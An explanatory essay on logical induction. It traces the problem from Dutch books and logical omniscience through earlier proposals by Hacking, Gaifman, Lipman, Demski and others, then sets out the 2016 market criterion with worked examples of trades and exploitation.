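# Logical induction as a way of valuing sentences: from prices to expected values and utilities

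## Sentences, prices and coherence

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical statements and revising those probabilities as more theorems are proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to handle a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory leaves out.

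Their example is a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An onlooker who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and she has to look at the coin to resolve it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which she has not worked out. Her uncertainty is then logical, and she could resolve it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

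### Sentences and propositions

Here, a sentence is a string of symbols in a formal language that makes a claim. "1 + 1 = 2" and "Not not (1 + 1 = 2)" make the same claim, but they are different sentences because they are different strings. Logicians write φ and ψ (phi and psi) for sentences in general.

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that different people can believe or doubt in common, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. On one well-known theory, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. The proposition that it will rain tomorrow is then the set of worlds in which it rains tomorrow.

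Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds works well for claims about rain but badly for mathematics. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so all mathematical truths are the same proposition, the set of all worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) pairs "If Rome is in Italy, Rome is in Italy" with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The Rome sentence is trivial, while Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. If credences attach to sets of worlds, nobody can be sure of one and unsure of the other. Garrabrant and colleagues attach probabilities to sentences instead, which raises the question of how the probabilities of the two sentences should relate.

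### Theories and proofs

A theory, written Γ (gamma), is a set of axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite chain of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. In the 2016 setup the only rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ".

Two sentences are provably equivalent when Γ proves that one is true if and only if the other is. The proof takes about a line for φ and "not not φ", but for some other pairs it can take years to find. Any two theorems of Γ are provably equivalent, even if their subjects are unrelated, because Γ proves both.

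A sentence is decidable in Γ if Γ proves it or its negation, and independent of Γ if Γ proves neither. Claims about particular digits of π are decidable in Peano arithmetic, because one can compute the digits and write out the steps as a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, some sentences are independent of it, including one that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

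For Garrabrant and colleagues, a "world" is just an assignment of true or false to every sentence, which is less than philosophers mean by the word. They allow contradictory worlds because a limited reasoner cannot always tell which assignments contain a contradiction. The worlds consistent with Γ are those that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem of Γ true. Decidable sentences have the same truth value in all of these consistent worlds, while independent sentences are true in some and false in others.

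### Belief as a price

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied credences to bets. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* equates a credence of ½ that a coin lands heads with valuing at 50 cents a bet that pays $1 on heads.

In logical induction, a reasoner trades shares in sentences. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n, written P_n(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ on that day, and the reasoner will buy or sell at that price. At a price of $0.40, the buyer gains $0.60 if φ is true and loses $0.40 if it is false. A reasoner with credence 0.40 therefore expects to gain 0.40 × $0.60 − 0.60 × $0.40 = $0 from buying, and so considers the price fair to both buyer and seller.

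Prices that each look fair can still allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are all fair by the reasoner's own prices but together lose the reasoner money whatever happens. Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 0.40 and "not not φ" at 0.55. A trader buys one share of φ for 0.40 and sells one share of "not not φ" for 0.55.

| Trader's account | If φ is true | If φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cash left from the two trades | +0.15 | +0.15 |
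| Income from the share of φ | +1.00 | 0 |
| Payment owed on "not not φ" | −1.00 | 0 |
| Net gain | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The trader gains 15 cents in every consistent world, at the reasoner's expense. In a contradictory world where φ is false and "not not φ" is true, the trader would owe a dollar, collect nothing, and lose 85 cents overall. The profit is certain only because logic rules out that world, and the trader has to know that it does.

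Garrabrant and colleagues describe a milder form of this trade, in which the number of shares equals the gap between the two prices. Here the trader buys 0.15 shares and sells 0.15 shares, for a profit of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The trade shrinks as the prices converge and stops when they are equal.

Prices are coherent when there is a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ such that the price of each sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Theorems then have price 1, and sentences that Γ refutes have price 0. If Γ proves "if φ then ψ", the price of φ cannot exceed that of ψ. Provably equivalent sentences are true in the same consistent worlds, so they must have the same price. For example, φ and "not not φ" cannot have prices of 0.40 and 0.55.

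According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a Dutch book proves less about rationality than people sometimes suppose, because the reasoner can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookie. A more persuasive reading goes back to Ramsey, who treated the loss as a symptom of an underlying fault. A person with credences that allow a Dutch book would choose according to "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency, meaning that the person gives one option two conflicting evaluations.

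That reading requires saying when two bets are the same option, which depends on what a bet is about. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* uses the example "George Orwell is Eric Blair". Both names refer to the same man, so on standard accounts the claim is true in every possible world, and anyone less than certain of it will accept a bet that loses in every possible world. But if bets concern sentences, and a sure loss means a loss under every reading of the non-logical words, then doubting the claim does not lead to a sure loss, because on some reading "Eric Blair" names somebody else. The paper considers several more interpretations and concludes that Dutch book theorems cannot justify any principle of rationality.

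That is a serious objection to the classical argument, but it is weaker against logical induction, where the bets are on sentences by definition and the logical connectives and the theorems of Γ determine what counts as a sure gain. Garrabrant and colleagues also don't rely only on the analogy with Dutch books. They support their criterion by showing that many desirable properties follow from it.

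### Logical omniscience

Coherence is far too strong a requirement, though it looks modest in the double negation example. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, Γ proves it by computation, and so also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 then φ". Coherence then requires the price of φ to be at least the price of "1 + 1 = 2", which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to "not φ", so the price of φ has to be 0.

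So the only coherent prices for φ are 0 and 1, and the reasoner must pick the right one. A person who has not done the computation, and has no reason to favour any of the ten digits, will price φ at 0.10. A bookie who has done it can make a certain profit from that person. If the digit is a 7, the bookie buys a share for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If not, the bookie sells a share for 10 cents and never pays out. To be safe from every such bookie, the reasoner would have to know every theorem of Γ. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had already seen the difficulty in 1950. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is about reasoners who do not meet the condition.

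Yet 0.10 is the sensible answer. Someone who answers 0 or 1 without computing the digit is guessing, and a correct guess escapes the bookie only by luck. An answer of 0.10 follows the evidence but allows a sure loss, and it is hard to believe that the lucky guesser is more rational than the person who gives it.

Much simpler sentences raise the same problem. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with fourteen or fifteen ones they have to stop and count. Garrabrant and colleagues want to distinguish what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort, so they require credences to be explicit. They suggest picturing a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day.

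The 2016 paper opens with two conjectures that were unproved at the time, the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap below 70 million occurs between infinitely many pairs of primes. The bound fell to 246 in 2014 and had reached 186 by September 2026, with the conjecture still unproved, according to *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip.pl. One could ask how far each of these results should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. If Γ decides the conjecture, they cannot change a coherent reasoner's credence, because it was already 0 or 1 before Zhang began.

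The Riemann hypothesis is a sharper example. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) notes that Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof on 20 November 2026. A coherent reasoner who accepted the axioms behind that proof would have been certain of the hypothesis in 2016, without a proof. No actual mathematician was in that position. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but restrict the bookies to strategies that a program can work out quickly.

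### Three things that go by the name of value

*Logical Induction* defines a "valuation" as any function that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. Depending on context, Garrabrant and colleagues read the numbers as prices, probabilities or truth values, so a world is a valuation that uses only 0 and 1. The numbers don't measure goodness, and they need not be coherent. A function that gives φ 0.40 and "not not φ" 0.55 is still a valuation, even though the two sentences are logically equivalent.

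An expected value is an average of the values a quantity might take, weighted by their probabilities. With credence 0.10 on each possible digit, the expected value of the 87,653rd digit of π is 4.5, even though 4.5 is not a digit. A ticket that pays $50 if the digit is a 7 has an expected payout of $5. If the ticket pays $1 instead, its expected payout in dollars equals the credence that the digit is a 7, so the two are easy to confuse.

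A utility is a number for how good things are according to an agent. It differs from money, as an example in the encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books shows. A person has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. For this reason, some defenders of the Dutch book argument state the stakes in utility. Utility also differs from probability. A price of 0.95 on "the dam breaks tonight" means that the reasoner expects a flood, but it doesn't measure how bad the flood would be. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a proposition has a utility, called its desirability, which is separate from its probability.

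### Preferring one description to another

An attitude is hyperintensional if it can differ between two sentences that are necessarily equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a job applicant who hears either that she has a 40% chance of success or a 60% chance of failure. The two reports are true in the same circumstances, but people are more inclined to expect a good outcome after hearing the first. That looks like a plain mistake. But it is also hyperintensional to be sure of Peano's axioms and unsure of some distant consequence of them, and nobody can avoid that.

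When the attitude is a preference, it can cost the agent money. If an agent will pay $55 for an option under one description and sell the same option for $40 under another, a trader can sell it the option for $55, describe the option the other way, and buy it back for $40. The agent then holds what it held before, less $15, and the trader can repeat the process. The Dutch book on φ and "not not φ" works the same way, with smaller sums.

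The loss depends on somebody knowing that the two descriptions are equivalent. An agent that keeps losing money has no excuse if the proof is one line long. But if the proof is long and nobody has found it, assigning two different numbers may be the best anyone can do, and requiring them to be equal from the first day would again require omniscience. It seems more reasonable to ask that the difference disappear over time, preferably before anyone finds the proof.

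A further question is whether the method extends from credences to utilities. That looks harder than pricing sentences, because a proof can settle whether φ is true, and so what a share in φ pays, but it is not obvious what would settle how good φ is.

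## Before 2016: relaxing the demand that equivalent sentences be valued alike

Attempts to require less than coherence long predate logical induction. In 1950, Good both pointed out the difficulty and suggested a weaker condition for limited reasoners. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility, asked in 1967 whether anyone could improve the theory so that people need not act on every logical implication of what they know (quoted in Lipman 1999, *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*). He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it.

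### Coherence with what one has worked out

In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a fix in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". The usual rule is that every logical truth has probability 1. Hacking required this only when the person knows that the sentence is a logical truth. Similarly, she must be at least as confident of ψ as of φ only once she knows that φ implies ψ.

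This changes what a Dutch book shows. A trader who buys φ at 0.40 and sells "not not φ" at 0.55 is sure of a profit only because the two sentences cannot differ in truth value. A reasoner who offers these prices doesn't see her loss as certain until she notices that the sentences are equivalent.

Hacking's rule gives the right result for the person who answers 0.10 about a digit of π, but it is very weak. A mathematician who has good evidence, but no proof, that two conjectures are equivalent could give one a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99 without breaking the rule. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to every proposal that suspends the laws of probability until a proof is found, because they wanted to know which probabilities to hold before then.

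The logician Haim Gaifman had already given an exact account of full coherence in 1964. Probabilities on sentences correspond to a probability measure over the worlds consistent with Γ exactly when they meet three conditions:

1. If Γ proves φ, then φ has probability 1.
2. If Γ refutes φ, then φ has probability 0.
3. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then the probability of "φ or ψ" is the probability of φ plus the probability of ψ.

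These conditions don't mention worlds, which makes them convenient to check. They also imply that provably equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. If φ and ψ are provably equivalent, then Γ proves that exactly one of φ and "not ψ" is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities of ψ and "not ψ" add up to 1 for the same reason, so φ and ψ must have the same probability.

No program can compute probabilities like these for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, because it would have to give 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and no program can separate the two in all cases. One can think of Gaifman's conditions as describing a reasoner with unlimited time to think, whereas Hacking's rule applies to a person at one moment, with whatever she has proved so far.

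### Preferences that depend on the description

Economists reached the same problem by studying choice. In Savage's framework, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and a person's preferences among acts reveal both her probabilities and her utilities. Lipman imagines an agent who must choose between $100 and a box. According to a rule written on a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise holds $200.

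If the digit is not a 1, then it is not a 1 in any consistent state, so the box pays $200 in every state and is the same as a gift of $200 in Savage's framework. The framework therefore cannot represent an agent who takes the $100 because she is unsure about the digit.

One could add states in which the digit is a 1, which philosophers call impossible worlds. Lipman has several objections to including them all from the start. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, she needs at least 100,000 states and preferences over every act defined on them, which is a strange demand to make of someone with limited reasoning ability. Some of the states would be bizarre, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Savage's axioms also require sensible preferences conditional on any event, so the agent would need a view on what to choose after learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than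 *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

Lipman infers which impossible worlds to include in the model from the agent's choices. He begins with the consistent states and a preference relation for each consistent set of sentences that the agent might receive as information. An agent who maximises expected utility over the consistent states must respond identically to logically equivalent information, because both versions rule out the same states. If she responds differently, Lipman adds impossible worlds in which one version is true and the other is not. Her choices do not always determine a unique set of impossible worlds.

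The construction puts two conditions on how the agent handles information. One set of sentences covers another for her if adding the second set to the first doesn't change her preferences. Lipman requires that covering be transitive and that one set cover another exactly when it covers each sentence in the other. He proves that she chooses like an expected utility maximiser on the enlarged set of states if these conditions hold, a utility function can represent her preferences given each piece of information, and a mild technical assumption is met.

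Transitivity is a stronger assumption than it looks, as Lipman admits. An agent with a fixed amount of time to think might have just enough to deduce *B* from *A*, or *C* from *B*. Given only *A*, she would run out of time before reaching *C*. Her covering relation isn't transitive, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. This omission is awkward because limited computing time is what makes omniscience implausible. Lipman also excludes people who know that two descriptions are equivalent but still react differently to them.

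In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) do not take a set of states as given. Their agent chooses among small programs. A program is either a basic action, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", or a conditional of the form "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a test written in a simple logical language and *a* and *b* are programs. Since programs are strings of symbols, two of them can differ even if an outside observer considers them equivalent.

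Their main example is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. One group of subjects read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and another read how many would have died.

| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
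| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Eighteen percent of those who saw the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the deaths. Blume and colleagues model this by using separate tests for "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die", with nothing in the language to connect them. Each person has her own theory, which is a list of the tests she takes for granted, and it includes the connection as an axiom only if she sees it.

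The central assumption about preferences is a cancellation axiom. It applies to two collections of programs, matched in pairs, that lead to the same basic actions the same number of times in every situation her theory allows. Under the axiom, she can't find each program in one collection at least as good as its partner and some program strictly better. When each collection contains one program, she must therefore be indifferent between any two programs that her theory makes equivalent. Blume and colleagues construct the states, the outcomes, a probability and a utility function from preferences of this kind.

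This is close to Hacking's idea, applied to preference. The agent must respect only the equivalences she accepts. In the basic version she still accepts many, because "and" and "not" have their ordinary meaning. She must, for example, be indifferent between "if *t* then *a* else *b*" and "if not not *t* then *a* else *b*". To model someone who is confused by a double negation, Blume and colleagues have to allow nonstandard states where *t* and "not *t*" are both true, or where neither is.

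*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) continues this work by using language to describe an action's results as well as its conditions. It uses do(φ) for the action of making φ true. A policy-maker might compare do("the minimum wage is $15") with doing nothing. This description leaves most of the result open, such as whether businesses close or automation spreads. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that an agent whose preferences meet four axioms behaves as if she fills in these details by moving to the "closest" state where φ is true, and then maximises expected utility. Her preferences determine which state counts as closest. Two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can therefore disagree about a policy because they imagine it carried out differently.

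They suggest that people might react differently to a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour and a rule that every business owner must pay at least that much. Their framework can represent this difference if the two rules are separate basic sentences, but not if they are equivalent by propositional logic alone, because one of the axioms then forces indifference between them. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023) extends the approach to sequences of actions.

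Other recent work fills gaps that Lipman left. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) show how an observer can work out from an agent's behaviour which implications the agent has failed to see. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) studies games in which utility depends directly on wording, so a player can value two descriptions differently even if she knows they are equivalent.

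An economist can use these theorems to describe an agent who has missed an equivalence, but they don't specify how soon she should have noticed it. That requires an account of how an agent reasons, which artificial intelligence researchers supplied for beliefs.

### Building a theory at random

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski defined probabilities using a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time. A simple random grammar produces sentences, with short ones more likely than long ones. The process runs forever, keeping each new sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is in the resulting theory.

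The probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence cannot contradict the sentences already in the theory, so the process eventually draws and keeps it. If φ is in the theory and φ implies ψ, anything that would exclude ψ would also contradict φ, so ψ is eventually added too. Two equivalent sentences therefore end up in the same theories and have the same probability.

No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so no program can run this process exactly. Demski's approximation spends a limited time *t* looking for a contradiction after each draw and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. A run ends when φ or its negation appears. The program then records which one appeared, increases *t* and starts again. As the number of runs grows, the share that end in φ approaches the exact probability.

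Demski acknowledged a weakness in how the prior handles generalisations. Ideally, a reasoner who checks more and more instances of "every number has property *F*" and never finds an exception would become certain of it in the limit. Under Demski's prior this need not happen. Some true generalisations are independent of the axioms, so their negations are also consistent with the axioms. The process may draw the negation first, so the generalisation never reaches probability 1.

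Another problem is how to use statistical evidence. In notes on a workshop about logical priors, Jeremy Hahn asks that a reasoner who learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless there is a logical reason not to. Hahn finds that existing proposals, including Demski's, do not meet this condition. If 90% of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property, and a short but intractable formula picks out one of those numbers, Demski's prior gives a probability of about 0.5 to the claim that this number has the property, probably because the claim and its negation are about equally short and both are compatible with the statistic.

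### The price of believing every true generalisation

Marcus Hutter and colleagues wanted certainty about generalisations. Their proposal, in "Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic" (2012) and "Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning" (2013), uses what they call the Gaifman condition, which is separate from the three conditions above. This condition requires the probability of "every number has property *F*" to equal the limit, as *n* grows, of the probabilities that the first *n* numbers all have it. If every instance is provable, each of those probabilities is 1, so the generalisation also has probability 1.

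No computable process can approximate probabilities that fully obey this attractive rule. Demski reported this in July 2013 in a mailing-list discussion of *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the mathematician Will Sawin had written up a more precise result, which MIRI made public in *New report* (2014).

The result concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has a certain property that a program can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A Π₂ sentence states that for every number there is another number such that the pair has a checkable property. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it states that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime.

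Sawin and Demski studied computable sequences of probability assignments that converge to a limit with some plausible coherence properties. They proved that if the limit gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1, then for any ε > 0 it gives some short, true Π₂ sentence a probability below ε.

A self-referential sentence shows why some requirement must be relaxed. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence ψ that means "for every day, there is a later day on which this program gives ψ a probability below ε". Running the program gives the probability on any given day, so ψ is a Π₂ sentence.

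Suppose ψ is false. Then from some day *m* onwards, the program never gives ψ a probability below ε. That fact is a true Π₁ sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain of it in the limit. But it implies that ψ is false, so the probability of ψ must go to 0 and therefore fall below ε after day *m*. This is a contradiction, so ψ is true. The program therefore gives ψ a probability below ε on infinitely many days, and since the probabilities converge, their limit is at most ε. Starting with a smaller number in place of ε brings the limit strictly below ε.

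Hutter and colleagues' condition would also make the reasoner certain of every true Π₂ sentence. Each instance of such a sentence is a claim that some number with a checkable property exists, and if the claim is true, exhibiting the number proves it. By the theorem, no computable sequence can converge to such probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues put computability first on their list of requirements. A reasoner that keeps it, along with coherence in the limit, must either remain less than certain of some true generalisations or nearly disbelieve some true Π₂ sentences. Remaining uncertain seems much better, so the weakness that Demski acknowledged looks less like a defect of his particular prior.

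### Inductive coherence

Convergence to coherent probabilities is still a weak guarantee. Suppose φ is the sentence that a certain long computation outputs 0. A program could give φ a probability of 0.99 one day and 0.03 the next, for no reason, and settle on the right answer only after running the computation. Its probabilities would still be coherent in the limit. But the point of giving φ a probability was to have a reasonable estimate before running the computation.

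Requiring probability 1 by day *n* for every theorem with a proof of at most *n* steps doesn't help, because the program can still give φ any probability until the day it reaches the proof. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) instead looks at infinite sequences of sentences. It calls a sequence quickly computable if a program can write out its *n*th sentence in time bounded by a polynomial in *n*. The sentences in such a sequence can still be very hard to prove.

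Let M_n(φ) be the probability that a program M gives φ on day *n*. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. The probability of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
2. If a sequence φ₁, φ₂, … is quickly computable and Γ proves that each sentence implies the next, then M_n(φ_n) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable, and for every *n* Γ proves that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

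The probabilities of equivalent sentences now approach each other, by nearly the same argument as under Gaifman's conditions. Suppose a program quickly writes out pairs φ_n and ψ_n, and Γ proves each pair equivalent. Exactly one of φ_n, "not φ_n" and the contradiction is true, so the sum of their probabilities tends to 1. The same holds for ψ_n, "not φ_n" and the contradiction. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n) tends to 0.

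This holds even if the length of the shortest proof for the *n*th pair grows faster than exponentially in *n*. From some day on, M gives the two members of each day's pair nearly the same probability, possibly long before anyone could find the proof. But this guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole. For a single pair, it implies only that the two probabilities agree in the limit, with no bound on when they become close.

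Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues constructed an inductively coherent program by changing Demski's random process to draw programs instead of single sentences. A post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* also describes this change. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list. If a short program prints only theorems, the process is almost sure to draw it within some fixed number of draws, and no consistent theory gives grounds for rejecting it. The process then accepts all of the program's theorems at once, including those it is far from being able to prove. The computable version is far too slow to be practical, since on day *n* it has to consider 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each.

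Inductive coherence does not ensure a sensible probability for a sentence that has no useful logical relation to anything already settled, such as a claim about a digit of π too distant to compute. For a sequence of such digits, the conditions make the probabilities of the ten possible values add up to nearly 1, but Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues had no reason to expect that each value would get a tenth. A separate paper from the same year had a method that could learn frequencies of this kind, but they did not yet know how to combine it with inductive coherence. Coherence in the limit does not help either, because it permits any probability for "the digit is a 7" until somebody has computed the digit.

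## 2016: the market criterion and an algorithm that meets it

*Logical Induction* handles logical relations and frequencies with a single method. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and designed their algorithm around just two: it is computable, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten more followed, including sensible frequencies for digits of π and coherence in the limit, which means that the price of each sentence φ converges to a limit price, P_∞(φ), and that these limit prices are coherent. The algorithm lacks three of the others: it is not efficient, it cannot choose which questions to work on, and it does not become certain of every true generalisation, which no computable and coherent method can do.

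### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A pricing gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market that gives only finitely many sentences a non-zero price each day, so each day's prices can be written as a finite list.

No program can compute the fully coherent prices that Gaifman described, so a market offers a computable approximation each day. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities if they must give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and not only to every theorem. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

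Theorems reach the market through a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process can also be pictured as an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true. As theorems arrive, fewer worlds remain plausible. The test treats a sentence beginning "for every number" as a single unit, so a plausible world can make "every number has property *F*" true and "7 has property *F*" false until D_n contains a theorem connecting the two. The test is this lenient because a program can check in finite time whether a truth assignment to finitely many sentences fits D_n, but can't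 in general check whether it is consistent with all of Γ.

The market's only input from mathematics is a stream of reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false", so it can run without interpreting any of the sentences.

### Trades

If φ costs 0.40 and ψ costs 0.30, buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ costs 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60, so Garrabrant and colleagues write the order as −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Its value in a world is what this expression equals when each sentence true in that world is replaced by 1 and each false one by 0.

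| World | Value of −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ |
|---|---|
| φ true, ψ false | +2.40 |
| both true | +0.40 |
| both false | −0.60 |
| φ false, ψ true | −2.60 |

At the market's own prices the order is worth −0.60 + 1.20 − 0.60 = 0. That is true of every order, because the cash term is simply the cost of the shares with its sign reversed. In general, a trading strategy for day n is an expression

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξ_kφ_k, where c = −(ξ₁P_n(φ₁) + … + ξ_kP_n(φ_k)).

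An expression of this form, a weighted sum of sentences plus a cash term, is called an affine combination. The weights ξ (xi) are formulas that take the prices up to and including day n as input. A trader may build them from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximums, and division in the form 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. The double negation trade from the first section is an affine combination with weight P_n(not not φ) − P_n(φ) on φ and the opposite weight on "not not φ".

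A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one per day. It is efficiently computable if a program, given only the number n, can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program outputs a formula, and the prices are substituted into it afterwards. The algorithm relies on this because it must compute with a trader's response to every possible price before it can set one.

If φ and "not φ" together cost well under a dollar, a trader can buy both and gain without predicting which is true. A trader can therefore contribute one small piece of logical knowledge, whereas ordinary methods for pooling predictions require each expert to forecast the event.

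Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their 2017 abridgement that the choice of polynomial time matters little. A stricter limit on the traders gives a market that runs faster but whose prices reflect fewer patterns.

### Exploitation

A trader's net worth on day n in a particular world is its cash so far plus the value of all its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set of its net worths, over every day n and every world plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

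Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states this as the requirement that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. Levine's example of a sentence to price is the claim that another computer program will cooperate in a game, which a reasoner may need to judge before any proof is available.

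In the paper's first example, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the theorem first appears in the deductive process on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |
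| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

On day 10, every world in which the shares are worthless stops being plausible. The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows by 50 cents a day from day 10 on, so the trader exploits the market.

If the trader does the same with a sentence that Γ neither proves nor refutes, the worlds in which it loses money always remain plausible. After n days, its plausible net worth ranges from −n/2 to +n/2. Since this range has no lower bound as n grows, the trader does not exploit the market. This is the right result, because nothing in Γ makes 0.50 a mistaken price for such a sentence.

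The second example shows that a trader can still profit from sentences that never settle. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. It also refutes neither, because refuting one would prove the other. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all.

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| both true | $20 | +$15 |
| exactly one true | $10 | +$5 |
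| neither true | 0 | −$5 |

Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, the bottom row is no longer plausible. The shares are then worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even though no proof will ever show which of the two sentences is true. If the prices stay the same and the trader keeps buying, it exploits the market. *Logical Induction* often loosely describes shares as paying out on proof, but the definition values them by plausible worlds, so it also constrains the prices of independent sentences. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, an online discussion of the paper, includes useful prices for statements that will never be proved or disproved among the paper's many interesting results.

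The criterion rules out errors that an efficient trader could keep exploiting forever, but by itself it sets no deadline for correcting them. A trader may make a million dollars, provided that its plausible profits stay below some fixed limit. A market may price everything absurdly for its first million days and still meet the criterion.

### Why a trader may not change its mind abruptly

The prices and what the traders want to buy depend on each other. This circularity becomes a problem when the traded sentences are about the prices themselves. For example, Gödel's methods can be used to write a sentence χ (chi) that means "the price of χ on day n is below 0.50". The market is a computer program, so Γ can prove or disprove χ by computing that price.

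If the price is 0.30, then χ is true, and a buyer gains 70 cents a share. If the price is 0.50 or more, χ is false, and a seller keeps the whole price. A trader who buys one share at any price below 0.50 and sells one share at any price from 0.50 upwards would therefore make at least 50 cents whatever the price. With a new sentence of this kind every day, such a trader could exploit any market, so no market would meet the criterion.

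Garrabrant and colleagues block this by requiring that a strategy depend continuously on the prices, which the permitted operations guarantee. A trader must therefore shift gradually from buying to selling. It might buy 10 × (0.50 − p) shares at price p, with a cap of one share either way. It would then buy one share at 0.40 and half a share at 0.45, and sell half a share at 0.55. At 0.50 it would do nothing, although χ is false there and a share is worth nothing. Any continuous strategy that buys χ at one price and sells it at another has some price in between where it does neither.

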